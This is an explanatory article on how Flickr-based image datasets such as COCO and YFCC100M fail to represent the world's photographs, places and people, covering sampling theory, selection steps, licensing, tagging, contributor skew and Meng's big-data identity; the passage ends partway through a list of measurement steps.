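# Photo-sharing datasets for machine learning: finding, testing and documenting who and what they leave out

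## What photo-sharing datasets are, and what it means to call one representative

A photo-sharing dataset is a collection of images that researchers gather from a website where people post their own photographs. Developers use these datasets to train machine-learning models, adjusting each model on many examples until it can recognise or describe what they show. They also use them to test the finished model on images that were not used in training. Several of the best-known datasets come from Flickr.

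The Vancouver company Ludicorp launched Flickr in 2004. Yahoo bought the site in 2005, and the photo company SmugMug has owned it since 2018. Members upload photos and videos, add titles and tags (keywords), and make each one public or private. By 2024 the site had reportedly taken in about 10 billion photos. Flickr is useful to researchers because the tags make its images searchable and because it hosts the web's largest collection of photos under Creative Commons licences. These standard licences, written by a nonprofit of the same name founded in 2001, let photographers permit reuse on conditions such as crediting the photographer, not using the photo commercially or not sharing altered versions. A dataset builder who meets the conditions can copy and redistribute the photos without contacting each owner.

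### The main datasets from Flickr

Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, in *Microsoft COCO* (2014) to help models find objects in cluttered everyday scenes. They hired crowd workers to outline 2.5 million objects of 91 types in 328,000 images. They chose Flickr because a web image search for "dog" tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame, while amateurs' photos on Flickr are less often composed that way. They also searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned busier pictures, and took at most five photos by any one photographer within a short period. COCO remains a standard benchmark, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a paper on methods for explaining object detectors, ranks it among the most reputable datasets in the field.

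Google followed in 2016 with Open Images, about nine million Flickr photos under a licence that requires only credit, with labels and boxes for training image classifiers and object detectors. ImageNet dates from 2009 and comes only partly from Flickr. Its makers used search engines to find some 14 million images for about 22,000 categories, for training and comparing systems that name the object in a picture. *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 2* (Salvaggio, 2024), an essay for the Flickr Foundation, cites the researcher Nicolas Malevé for the estimate that nearly half of ImageNet's photos came from Flickr addresses.

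The largest of the group is YFCC100M, the Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons 100 Million dataset, which Yahoo's research lab released in 2014. It lists 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that Flickr members uploaded between 2004 and 2014. The original release was a 12.5-gigabyte file that gave each item's web link, the member who posted it, the camera, the dates, the licence, and any title, description, tags and geotag (latitude and longitude), but not the photos and videos themselves. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (*YFCC100M*, 2015) wanted one large collection that universities and companies could share legally, in place of the many private ones that teams had gathered for themselves. About a third of COCO's images are also in YFCC100M.

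OpenAI also used YFCC100M to train CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from images paired with text. According to Salvaggio, roughly 15 million of CLIP's 400 million training pairs (just under 4%) came from YFCC100M. Other researchers then used CLIP to choose web images that matched their captions well enough for LAION-5B, a far larger dataset for image generators. So the photos Yahoo's researchers chose to list in 2014 may have had some effect, probably small, on collections that contain little from Flickr.

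### Target population, sampling frame and sample

Matthew Salganik's textbook Bit by Bit explains the terms survey researchers use to describe how a collection can fail to match what it is meant to describe. The target population is the full set someone wants to draw conclusions about. The sampling frame is the list items can come from, and the sample is what the researcher picks from that list.

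His example is the American magazine *Literary Digest*'s attempt to predict the 1936 presidential election. The target population was the people who would vote. The frame was about 10 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and the magazine wrote to all of them. About 2.4 million people replied, roughly a thousand times as many as answer a modern political poll. The replies indicated a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Telephones and cars were still fairly new and expensive, so the frame included too many wealthy people, who leaned towards Landon. His supporters were also more likely to return the ballot. Both are cases of selection bias, the error that arises when some members of the target population are more likely than others to enter the data. More replies would have reduced the random error but not the selection bias.

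People can easily make the same mistake with YFCC100M because it contains 100 million items. Its sampling frame is the public, Creative Commons-licensed items uploaded to Flickr over ten years. A photo outside that frame could not be included, however many items the researchers drew. The target population is much harder to identify than the frame.

### Three things "the world's images" could mean

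Someone who wants a dataset to represent the world's images might mean all the photographs that people have taken, including those that never left a phone or a shoebox. That is a definite set, but no one has a list of it, and Flickr holds only a small part of it. Thomee and colleagues note that Facebook alone was receiving more than 350 million new photos a day. At that rate, Facebook took in as many photos as the whole of YFCC100M in about seven hours.

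Or they might mean all the scenes a camera could record. A maker of delivery robots needs a dataset that represents these scenes, because the robots will travel along streets that nobody has thought worth photographing. But scenes have no natural unit, so a street could count as one scene or as a thousand at different times of day and night. Someone also has to decide whether to weight the count by land area, by time or by the number of people who pass through.

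A third reading is that a representative dataset reflects all people and how they live. Censuses at least offer something to compare it with, but people appear in photographs at very different rates, some thousands of times and some never.

The three readings give different results even in simple cases. The Eiffel Tower would appear often in a perfect sample of photographs, rarely in a sample of scenes, and almost never in a sample of how people live. An ordinary stove would be rare in the sample of photographs but common in the sample of how people live, because most households cook every day and hardly anyone photographs it. The choice of reading also determines whether prolific photographers skew a dataset. YFCC100M's items come from 578,268 members, an average of about 170 each, yet one street photographer accounts for some 200,000. That may be correct if the target population is photographs,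 because some people do take far more pictures than others. If the target is people's surroundings, the places he photographs count more than a thousand times as much as the average member's.

A definition of "representative" should also include a date. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), a history of the word, quotes two epidemiologists who say representativeness is always "a historical concept", tied to a time and a place. Even a perfect sample of photographs from 2004 to 2014 would represent only those years.

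### What people mean by a "representative sample"

In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found that writers used the phrase "representative sample" with nine meanings. Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, a guide for survey researchers, explains six of them and treats the other three, which appeared only in statistics journals, as varieties of the sixth. He also reports that the confusion was worse in scientific papers than in newspapers, and worst in statistical papers.

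*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) sorts the six into three concepts that a dataset builder can measure. Reflection means that each group's share of the dataset matches its share of the target population. Coverage means that every relevant group is present in usable numbers, whatever its share. Representatives are single items that each stand for a whole group, such as a photo that illustrates a type of house.

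| Meaning in Kruskal and Mosteller | The same claim about a photo dataset | Measurable concept |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | "These images are representative", with no evidence | None; avoid it |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing about a photo made it likelier to get in | Reflection or coverage, depending on the aim |
| Miniature of the population | If 18% of people live in India, 18% of the portraits are of people there | Reflection |
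| Typical or ideal case | One kitchen stands for the kitchens of a region | Representatives |
| Coverage of the population | Every country appears, in whatever proportion | Coverage |
| Vague term, made precise later | "Representative", then an exact account of how the photos were drawn | Depends on the method |

Each concept is measured differently. For reflection, a builder can compute the distance between two distributions, for instance the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one into the other if both were piles of earth. Coverage can be measured with a diversity measure such as entropy, −Σ s ln s, where s is each group's share of the dataset. Entropy is highest when all groups are the same size. For representatives, the usual measure is the average distance between a group's members and the item that stands for them.

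The typical case is probably the riskiest of the six meanings, because someone has to decide what is typical. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, the 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and then left Black schoolchildren's answers out of a table. Newspapers treated the book as a description of the whole country.

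Nobody can build a sample that is a true miniature of the population. In 1897 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer likened a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one, so that people could learn about the large barrel by studying the small one. Chasalow and Levy point out that the match would have to hold for every variable and every combination of variables. Ochsner repeats an example from the 1970s with eight ordinary characteristics, including sex, marital status, region and income level, none with more than six categories. Together they make 57,600 combinations, and one person for each would hardly be enough.

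Ochsner concludes from this that bias of this kind is a property of an estimate, so the same data can be biased for one question and sound for another. This applies equally to images. For example, a random sample from Flickr might work well for studying how the site's photographers use tags but badly for learning what the world's kitchens look like. Ochsner would also reserve the word "representative" for probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and never apply it to "big data". Salganik is more lenient. In Bit by Bit he argues that researchers can get good estimates from haphazard samples if they account for the process that produced the data. Still, both positions require a description of the selection process, which the word "representative" alone doesn't provide.

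Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 32 at the computer-vision conference ICCV the same year. They found appeals to coverage, meaning that the data span the variety in the population, in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers. Appeals to a miniature, meaning that the data match the population's proportions, appeared in 14% and 31%, and about 9% and 6% called the data representative without support.

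### Why one dataset seldom gives both reflection and coverage

An invented example shows the conflict. A team wants 10,000 photos of homes to measure how often a model misclassifies them. The photos will come from four regions that hold 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the population, and the true error rate is 10% in each region. The margins below are the usual 95% margins of error around that rate, in percentage points.

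| Region | Share of people | Photos if shares match | Margin | Photos if groups are equal | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6,000 | ±0.8 | 2,500 | ±1.2 |
| B | 30% | 3,000 | ±1.1 | 2,500 | ±1.2 |
| C | 9% | 900 | ±2.0 | 2,500 | ±1.2 |
| D | 1% | 100 | ±5.9 | 2,500 | ±1.2 |

With matching shares, the team can barely tell whether the model's error rate in region D is 5% or 15%. Splitting D's 100 photos into five income bands leaves 20 in each, too few to be of much use. Making the groups equal in size fixes this and raises entropy from 0.93 to 1.39, the maximum for four groups. But it also distorts estimates for the four regions as a whole. Suppose the share of homes with an indoor tap is 100% in A, 80% in B, 50% in C and 20% in D. The true overall figure is 88.7%, but a plain average over the dataset with equal groups gives 62.5%.

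A larger budget can resolve the conflict up to a point. To keep the true shares and still have 500 photos from region D, the team needs 50,000 photos, five times its budget. To have 500 photos of a group that makes up one person in ten thousand, it would need five million. Most teams therefore have to favour one aim, and the right choice depends on how they will use the data.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the trade-off on real US census records. From 156,532 Californian records they drew samples of 31,306 in several ways. One sample kept the population's shares of age, sex and race. Another was more spread out because people with unusual combinations of characteristics had a better chance of being included. They then fitted a simple regression to each sample to predict people's incomes. On Californians outside the training data, the sample with matching shares did better, with a mean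 squared error of 0.7915 against 0.8321. On the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the spread-out sample did better in 41 of the 50, and its error was about 4% lower on average. Its predictions also differed less between White and Native American Californians.

It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. A linear regression on nine columns of census data is very different from an image model, and the two researchers warn that sampling for spread helps a small group only if the sampling method picks out its members as unusual. The direction of the result still makes sense, because reflection helps when the model will be used on the population that the data reflect, while coverage helps protect against poor results if it is used on a different one.

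COCO's builders chose its categories to cover common objects. They combined an earlier benchmark's list with common words and with objects that children aged four to eight named around them. They then voted on the 272 candidates and dropped those for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. In the end, 82 of the 91 object types had more than 5,000 labelled examples. This is good coverage of objects, but the procedure set no minimum for countries or kinds of household.

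### How Yahoo's researchers assembled and checked YFCC100M

Thomee and colleagues filtered YFCC100M very little, leaving out items that members had marked as "screenshot" or "other". They then included as many videos as they could, because videos are rare on Flickr, and as many geotagged photos as they could, to help research on places and times. These two groups make up about half of the dataset, and the rest is a random sample of all the Creative Commons photos on the site.

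Half of YFCC100M is a probability sample, in the strict sense, of Creative Commons photos on Flickr. The other half was chosen to cover two kinds of item. As intended, the combined dataset almost certainly has a larger share of geotagged items than Flickr as a whole. About 48 million of its photos carry a location.

The researchers then asked whether the mixture was "a representative sample of real world photography". They compared it with another 100 million public photos and videos drawn from Flickr, from the same years and under any licence. They counted how often each country, each camera model and each month and year appeared, and compared content using 1,570 automatic detectors of things such as people, food and architecture. The average difference in share was 0.02 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest was 3.5 points, for videos from the United States, which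 made up 46.2% of the videos in YFCC100M and 42.7% of those in the comparison set. The researchers also noticed a tilt towards more professional cameras. They listed being "representative of real-world photography" among the dataset's strengths.

As a check on Flickr, this is respectable work, and more than most dataset builders of the time attempted. It could not have shown how Flickr differs from the world, because both sets came from Flickr and both left out anyone without a camera, an internet connection or an interest in the site. Salvaggio likewise notes that the test measured alignment with Flickr's content as a whole.

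A little algebra shows which part went unmeasured. Call a group's share of the dataset d, its share of public Flickr f, and its share of the target population w. The representation ratio, the group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the baseline, is d/w, and it splits into two factors:

d/w = (d/f) × (f/w)

The comparison estimates only the first factor. For American videos, the worst case in the comparison, that factor is 46.2/42.7, or 1.08. If the target population is the world's people, w is about 4.4%, the United States' share in 2014, so the second factor, f/w, is 42.7/4.4, or nearly 10. The comparison could therefore reveal an excess of 8% but not one of almost 900%, because it wasn't designed to measure the second factor. People may be the wrong baseline for videos. If the target is all the videos that anyone shot, w is the American share of those, and no census of videos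 exists to provide that figure.

The small average difference can also hide large losses, even for Flickr. Most countries, camera models and visual concepts make up a tiny share of any photo collection, so the difference between their share of Flickr and their share of the dataset is tiny too. If a country has 0.04% of public Flickr uploads and 0.02% of the dataset, the difference is 0.02 points, exactly the reported average, yet the country's share has halved. Listing the ratio of the two shares for each country would have shown such a loss. The detectors could also count only concepts that someone had defined. The researchers trained them on 15 million Flickr photos, so a kind of scene that rarely appears on the site was unlikely to have a detector.

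In computer vision at the time, "real-world" distinguished a dataset from older ones that showed single objects against blank backgrounds, or stock photographs. The term was accurate for a hundred million holiday snaps, street scenes and wedding anniversaries if it meant only "pictures that people took for their own reasons". The evidence does not show that they are a representative sample of the photographs people take around the world.

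Thomee and colleagues come close to the right claim in the same passage, where they conclude that the dataset resembles "the entire Flickr corpus". But they compared it only with public items, and private ones may well differ. The numbers support the narrower claim that, for the countries, cameras, dates and visual concepts compared, shares in YFCC100M lie within 3.5 percentage points of those among public Flickr uploads from 2004 to 2014. That is very useful to a researcher who studies Flickr, but one who wants to know about the world's photographs, scenes or people still has to find the second factor, which will have a different value for each.

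## Tracing how people, places and scenes drop out before a photo enters the dataset

Yahoo's researchers never measured f/w, the factor that compares public Flickr with the target population. It depends on steps that come before anyone builds a dataset. Someone with a camera and an internet connection has to join Flickr, think a scene worth photographing and upload the picture publicly. The other factor, d/f, depends on later steps. The photographer has to choose a licence that permits reuse, and perhaps add a geotag or tags. The curator's query has to find the photo, and the photo has to stay online until somebody downloads it. People, places and scenes drop out at each step, and the curator usually controls only the query.

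### How modest differences multiply

The chance that a scene gets into the dataset is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step:

P(included) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

The made-up figures below compare two regions, A and B, where people eat the same number of family meals. Each row gives the chance that a meal passes that step, given that it passed every step above.

| Step | Region A | Region B | A ÷ B |
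|---|---|---|---|
| Someone present has a camera and internet access | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| That person uses Flickr | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1.25 |
| They photograph the meal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| They upload the photo publicly | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| They choose a reusable licence | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| They add a geotag or tag | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| The photo matches the curator's query | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
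| The photo is still online later | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| **All eight steps** | **12.8 per million** | **3.0 per million** | **4.3** |

Region A's advantage is at most 25% at each step, yet its meals end up 4.3 times as likely to enter the dataset. Region B has half of the meals but supplies 19% of the photos, a representation ratio of 0.38. A query that worked equally well for both regions would raise B's chance by a quarter, to 3.7 per million, but A's meals would still be 3.4 times as likely to appear.

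The probabilities are conditional, so multiplying national averages isn't enough. For example, the few people in a poor region who use Flickr may be richer and keener on photography than their neighbours, and may upload as much as members anywhere. A village where nobody owns a camera can also enter the dataset through tourists' photos, though tourists will probably photograph different things than residents would.

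### Fewer photos from poorer countries and rural counties

For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched Flickr for 54 African countries and collected records of images from February 2004 to February 2022. They ran two queries for each country, the name alone ("Togo") and the name with "people" ("Togo people"), because builders of datasets such as COCO search in a similar way. They then ran the same searches for four European countries, each matched to an African country with a similar population but a much smaller economy. In all, they analysed about 1.5 million geotagged images. The table shows the matched pairs for the name-only query.

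| Countries | Population (millions) | Images found | Share with a geotag | Geotagged images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland / Sierra Leone | 8.75 / 8.30 | 535,843 / 52,530 | 24.2% / 13.9% | 129,518 / 7,303 | 17.7 |
| Finland / Central African Republic | 5.55 / 5.60 | 522,637 / 19,901 | 22.9% / 14.8% | 119,901 / 2,954 | 40.6 |
| Slovenia / Lesotho | 2.11 / 2.10 | 371,584 / 43,282 | 23.3% / 11.8% | 86,630 / 5,121 | 16.9 |
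| Cyprus / Djibouti | 0.92 / 0.98 | 371,504 / 36,029 | 21.0% / 14.4% | 77,826 / 5,179 | 15.0 |

Flickr returned 10.2 times as many images for Switzerland as for Sierra Leone, and the Swiss images were 1.74 times as likely to carry a geotag. These differences multiply, so Switzerland had 17.7 times as many geotagged images. South Africa had the most geotagged images of any African country, 128,294, but this was still slightly fewer than Switzerland, which has a small fraction of South Africa's population. São Tomé and Príncipe had 776.

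The number of geotagged images rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.41 for the name-only query), internet use (0.47) and GDP (0.60). Naggita and colleagues call all three links statistically significant, but the p-values they give for GDP, 0.160 and 0.059, are both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. These p-values also don't fit the correlation, because 0.60 across 54 countries would normally give a p-value far below 0.001. Unless the correlation and the p-values come from different tests, one or the other is probably wrong. The link with internet use is better supported, and it would be expected if people without a connection drop out at the start.

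A country's official language made no detectable difference. The researchers tested this because dataset builders usually search in English, which might favour countries where English is an official language. They sorted the countries into five groups by the status of English and found no correlation for any group. This may be because foreigners took most of the photos, so the country's language had little effect on how they labelled their pictures.

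To compare areas within countries, the team matched each image to the nearest point on a map of relative wealth from Facebook's Data for Good programme. In most countries, most images came from areas of middling wealth and the fewest came from the poorest areas. Algeria's images came mainly from rich districts in the big cities, while Madagascar's came mainly from poor areas along the main roads near national parks, where visitors seem to have taken them.

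Rural areas are also thinly covered in at least one rich country. Hecht and Stephens (2014), in *A Tale of Cities*, studied 52.0 million geotagged photos from the United States that about 522,000 members had uploaded before November 2012. To avoid counting a San Franciscan on holiday in Yosemite as a rural resident, they tried two rules for assigning members a home. The first chose the county where the member had taken the most photos. The second counted any county where the member had taken photos at least ten days apart. Big-city counties had 2.0 times as many photos per resident as entirely rural ones under the first rule and 2.4 times under the second. That gap was mild for social media at the time. Under the first rule, the ratio was 5.3 for tweets and 23.1 for check-ins on Foursquare, a location-sharing app.

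Hecht and Stephens found no significant difference between rural and urban areas in the number of Flickr members per resident, which suggests that rural people were as likely to join and then posted less. But the counts still included some tourists. Nine of the ten counties with the most members per resident contained a well-known national park or similar attraction. When the researchers assigned people to counties by geotags alone, San Juan County in Colorado, which has few residents and a scenic highway, had 1.19 Flickr members for every resident. Counting tourists as local members may hide a shortage of rural members.

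Education and occupation seem to matter too. Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, summarise a 2013 study of Californian counties by Li, Goodchild and Xu. Counties with more geotagged Flickr photos per resident tended to have younger, richer and better-educated populations. The study also linked posting to the share of residents who worked in management, business, science and the arts. These county-level findings don't show who took the photos, and the photographers may have been visitors, or residents with less education or other kinds of jobs.

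Yahoo's researchers named six cities where more than 10,000 different members had taken photos or videos included in YFCC100M: Hong Kong, London, New York, Paris, San Francisco and Tokyo. Some later descriptions misreport this as 10,000 images per city, which is far too low, since members used the tag "london" alone nearly a million times.

Most of this evidence is more than ten years old. The American photos in Hecht and Stephens stop in 2012, and YFCC100M stops in 2014. *Flickr Africa* runs to February 2022, but uploads of geotagged images from most of its countries peaked between 2010 and 2014. The age of the evidence matters little for someone training a model on YFCC100M, since the studies cover the same years as the dataset. But anyone planning to collect new photos from Flickr in 2026 can't assume that the site still has the same members.

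### What people photograph, and who is behind the camera

A shortage of photos from a place is easier to fix if the existing photos show a normal range of things. *Flickr Africa* is somewhat reassuring on this point. Naggita and colleagues paid crowd workers to answer six yes-or-no questions about 16,000 images, 2,000 from each of the eight matched countries. They suspected that foreigners had taken many of the African photos and wanted to see, among other things, whether nature dominated them. Nature was about as common in the African images (64%) as in the European ones (63%), and so were outdoor scenes (78% and 79%) and public places (90% of both). The share of images with people in them did vary between countries, from 33% in Djibouti to 69% in Sierra Leone.

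The questions were so coarse that a market in Freetown and a square in Zurich would get the same answers, whatever the photographer noticed or missed there. Still, only about one image in ten from either continent was taken in a home or other private setting, which counts against the simple idea that Flickr shows European homes and African wilderness. Photos of kitchens and bathrooms are scarce on Flickr wherever they are taken, and Flickr has far fewer photos of any kind from Africa.

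The bigger difference was in who took the pictures. The team compared each photo's geotag with the home listed on the photographer's Flickr profile. Non-locals took about 73% of the sampled images from Sierra Leone, 79% of those from the Central African Republic and 81% of those from Djibouti, compared with 41% for Switzerland and about 34% for Finland and Cyprus.

The samples came from different years, with the Swiss images mostly from 2004 to 2006 and the African ones from 2004 to 2012, so the researchers repeated the count on all the images they had. Non-locals took about 81% of the photos in Sierra Leone and 58% in Switzerland, which is still a large gap but a majority in both countries. Profiles are also only a rough guide to who is local. Someone who emigrated from Freetown to London and photographs a family wedding back home counts as non-local.

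Much depends on how "local" is defined. Johnson and colleagues showed this by applying four definitions, at the county level, to the 15.4 million geotagged YFCC100M photos from the mainland United States.

| A photo is local if it comes from… | Share of photos that are local | Share of members the rule could place |
|---|---|---|
| the county named on the member's profile | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| the county where the member took the most photos | 52.9% | 100% |
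| the county at the centre of the member's photos, if they cluster closely enough | 70.7% | 33.9% |
| a county where the member took photos at least ten days apart | 78.4% | 67.9% |

The percentages of local photos leave out members whom a rule could not place in any county. So a dataset builder could defensibly describe the same photos as mostly by locals or mostly by outsiders. The profile rule is close to the one in *Flickr Africa*, but the figures aren't comparable, because the American study counts someone who drives to the next county as a non-local, while the African one would count them as a local.

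The differences between counties hardly depended on the definition of "local". With age, income, race and occupation held equal, locals took a larger share of the photos in more urban counties. Rural America therefore has fewer photos per resident, and visitors took a larger share of them.

### Public photos, reusable licences and professional cameras

Outside researchers see only the photos that members make public, so none of these studies can measure how much is missing because members keep photos private. People probably hide pictures of their children and homes more often than pictures of mountains. If so, the finding that one image in ten shows a private setting, such as a home, applies only to public photos, and the share among all the photos members take may be much higher.

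The licence step is easier to measure, and it removes most of the remaining photos. In *Flickr Africa*, 80.5% of the images from the name-only query and 82.0% of those from the query with "people" were marked "All Rights Reserved". That is Flickr's default, so a photo becomes reusable only if its owner changes the setting. This licence dominated in every period from 2004 to 2022, and almost no one placed images in the public domain.

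Sierra Leone's 7,303 geotagged images may include roughly 140 openly licensed photos of private life, from a country of 8.3 million people over 18 years. This estimate assumes that the images follow the average shares, with 10% from private settings and 20% under a more open licence, and that these two traits are unrelated. The same calculation gives about 2,500 for Switzerland.

Companies that follow the licences can use even less of YFCC100M in their products. According to a breakdown Flickr published after the dataset's release, only 31.8% of its items carry a licence that allows commercial use, and 17.3% require nothing beyond credit to the photographer.

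People who choose an open licence may also differ from other Flickr photographers. Of the 25 most common cameras in YFCC100M, 22 are digital single-lens reflex models (DSLRs), which have interchangeable lenses and are used by professionals and serious hobbyists. The other three, all iPhones, together account for 2.4 million photos, fewer than the Canon EOS 400D alone. Yet iPhones were the most popular cameras on Flickr as a whole when Yahoo's researchers described the dataset. The researchers concluded that Creative Commons licences probably attract a particular group of members.

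This is plausible, but timing may explain part of it. YFCC100M goes back to 2004 and the iPhone went on sale in 2007, so a ranking over the whole decade will favour older cameras. The researchers' comparison with a random sample from the same years is a fairer test. That comparison also found a lean towards DSLRs, though no camera's share differed by more than 0.5 percentage points. Half a point is not negligible, since the most common camera took only 2.5% of the photos. In any case, sharp DSLR photos are a poor match for a model that has to work on blurred phone pictures taken in a dim room.

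### Geotags, tags and the curator's query

Many datasets keep only photos with a location, and people add locations at very different rates. Rwanda had 250,469 images in *Flickr Africa*, almost six times as many as Cape Verde, but only 7% of Rwanda's had a geotag, compared with 26% of Cape Verde's. Removing the images without geotags reduced the ratio to 1.5. A user of the filtered dataset would see fairly similar coverage of the two countries and would not know that photographers had uploaded far more images from Rwanda.

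YFCC100M's builders favoured geotagged photos. In the matched pairs, European images were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to have a geotag as African ones. If Creative Commons photos follow the same pattern, this preference also made the dataset more European.

Curators who search by text depend on what members wrote, and members often wrote nothing. Kalkowski, Schulze and colleagues, in *Real-time Analysis and Visualization of the YFCC100m Dataset*, found that 31% of YFCC100M items have no tags, 68% have no description and at least 26% have a title generated by a camera or program, such as "IMG 012345". Even when an item has tags, they may not describe the picture. Leaving out years, the most common tags include "nikon", "travel", "usa" and "canon".

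Tags also favour whatever the photographer found remarkable. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (Krell, Bernd and colleagues, 2017) describes a gesture researcher who wanted videos of people pointing a finger while they talked, but not at anything. Her search for "pointing" returned people shaking a finger in anger or pointing at an object or place, and she eventually dropped the question. People rarely tag the small hand movements of an ordinary conversation, or the ordinary trees along a street. A Flickr search for "stove" also tends to return stoves that were new, antique or on fire.

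The language of the search query also filters photos. In *Which Languages do People Speak on Flickr?* (2016), Koochali, Kalkowski and colleagues ran a language detector over the titles, descriptions and tags in YFCC100M. It identified a language for about 62% of the images and found 172 languages in all, but English dominated. English was the main language of the labels for 344,788 members, compared with 23,450 for Spanish, 13,045 for Portuguese and 11,145 for German. The detector made mistakes on short texts. It listed Scots as the second language of 7,530 members, more than it listed for Portuguese, but most of them were probably writing English. People may also label photos in English to reach a wider audience, so the numbers don't measure which languages members speak at home.

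An English query misses photos that their owners labelled only in another language, and a translated query may return different things. German uses *Mauer* for an outdoor wall and *Wand* for an indoor one. Koochali and colleagues show that the two words return quite different pictures, while an English search for "wall" would return a mixture.

Searching for a country by name can return photos from other countries. When Naggita and colleagues searched for "Chad", only 5.14% of the geotagged images came from Chad. The United States supplied 54.63%, the United Kingdom 16.58% and Canada 9.30%, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. The query "Guinea" returned more images from Papua New Guinea (29.97%) than from any other country, and "Republic of Congo" returned mostly images from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. Labelling images by search term would therefore have marked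 many photos from North America as Chadian. The team recommends checking the name against the geotag, which is safer but discards every photo without one.

Adding one word to a search changes the balance between countries. Searching by country name alone returned 99 times as many geotagged images for South Africa as for Equatorial Guinea. Adding "people" to the search raised the ratio to 274.

### Photos that disappear later

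YFCC100M began as a list of links to photos. When a member deletes a photo or makes it private, the link stops working, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards won't get that photo. Two teams that download the dataset a few years apart may therefore train on different photos. The losses may not be random, since people have more reason to remove a picture of a child or a former partner than a picture of a bridge.

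The damage to YFCC100M itself is limited because its makers later stored copies of the files. DSIAC's *Dataset* (2019), a catalogue page from a US Defense Department information centre, lists 99,171,688 image files in that archive. That is 34,876 (0.035%) fewer than the 99,206,564 photos Flickr counted at the release. Deletions or failed downloads could account for the difference.

Storing copies of photos keeps a dataset stable, but it also retains photos that their owners have since withdrawn. Naggita and colleagues published links instead, so that members could still remove their pictures or change the permissions. Their dataset will shrink as members do so.

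### A few members supplied half of YFCC100M

A photo that passes all the steps often enters the dataset with thousands of others by the same person. Kalkowski and colleagues counted 578,262 contributors to YFCC100M, while Flickr gives 581,099. Few of them are close to the average of about 170 items. The most active 1.7%, or 9,894 people, supplied half of all the items, about 5,000 each. Another 36% contributed five items or fewer, and together they account for less than 1% of the dataset.

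About 98,000 people, or 17% of contributors, contributed only one photo or video each. One street photographer contributed about 200,000 items, roughly twice as many as all of them combined.

A curator who counts only images can overestimate a dataset's variety. YFCC100M has 346,594 items tagged "trees", but if a few enthusiasts took most of them, a model might learn the look of those people's cameras and local parks. Kalkowski and colleagues warn about this and built a browser that shows which members supplied the results of a search. Some accounts belong to groups or apps, so a single "member" may be many people.

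### Why 100 million photos cannot make up for selection bias

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) worked out how useful a large, selective dataset is. He starts with a population of N items, each with a value G. For photographs, G could be 1 if the photo shows a city and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of G is the share of city photos. R is 1 for items in the dataset and 0 for the rest, and f is the fraction of the population that the dataset contains.

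The average in the dataset is the population mean of R × G divided by f. Subtract the true average and the error comes out as

error = [mean(R × G) − mean(R) × mean(G)] / f = Cov(R, G) / f

The covariance equals the correlation ρ between R and G times their two standard deviations. Because R is only ever 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives Meng's identity, where σ is the standard deviation of G:

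error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The correlation ρ measures how strongly inclusion depends on the quantity being studied. The middle term shrinks as the dataset covers more of the population, and σ grows as the items vary more. The equation is exact and requires no assumptions except that the recorded values are correct.

To see what the dataset is worth, compare it with a simple random sample of m items, whose average squared error is about σ²/m. The two are equally accurate when

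m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose the target population is 10 billion photographs, so that YFCC100M's 100 million items are 1% of it, and suppose ρ is 0.005. Then m = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404, so for this question the 100 million photos are as good as about 404 random ones. The formula uses the fraction of the population in the dataset, not the number of photos. A 1% dataset drawn from a population ten times as large, with the same ρ, would have a billion photos and still be only as good as about 404 random ones.

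Even a correlation of 0.005 can matter. If half of the 10 billion photos show cities, that correlation means that 1.05% of the city photos and 0.95% of the others get into the dataset. City photos then make up 52.5% of the dataset, when their true share is 50%. A researcher who treated the dataset as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points, but the real error would be 2.5 points, some 250 times as large. Meng warns that bigger datasets make us more confident in such wrong estimates.

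The figure of 0.005 comes from a large online survey before the 2016 American presidential election, in which the correlation between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, replies from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would predict his vote share about as well as a random sample of 400.

Photo datasets may well do much worse. The family meals at the start of this section differed 4.3-fold in their chance of inclusion, compared with 1.1-fold for the city photos. If two equal halves of the 10 billion photographs differed 4.3-fold, ρ would be about 0.06, and YFCC100M would estimate the size of either half about as accurately as three photos drawn at random.

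The identity applies to averages over a population, such as the share of photos that show a kitchen or the error rate of a finished model across all kitchens. It does not cover training a model to recognise a kitchen, and a biased collection can still be good for that. Each average has its own ρ, so the same dataset can be nearly useless for estimating one and accurate for another. Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R is 1 for everything in it. Meng could calculate it for the election only because officials had since counted the votes.

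## Measuring which places, scenes and people are missing

Nothing in a dataset's files records the images that stayed out, so a builder who wants to measure a gap has to compare the dataset with figures from elsewhere. The work has five steps:

1. Choose the attributes to measure, such as country, type of room or skin tone.
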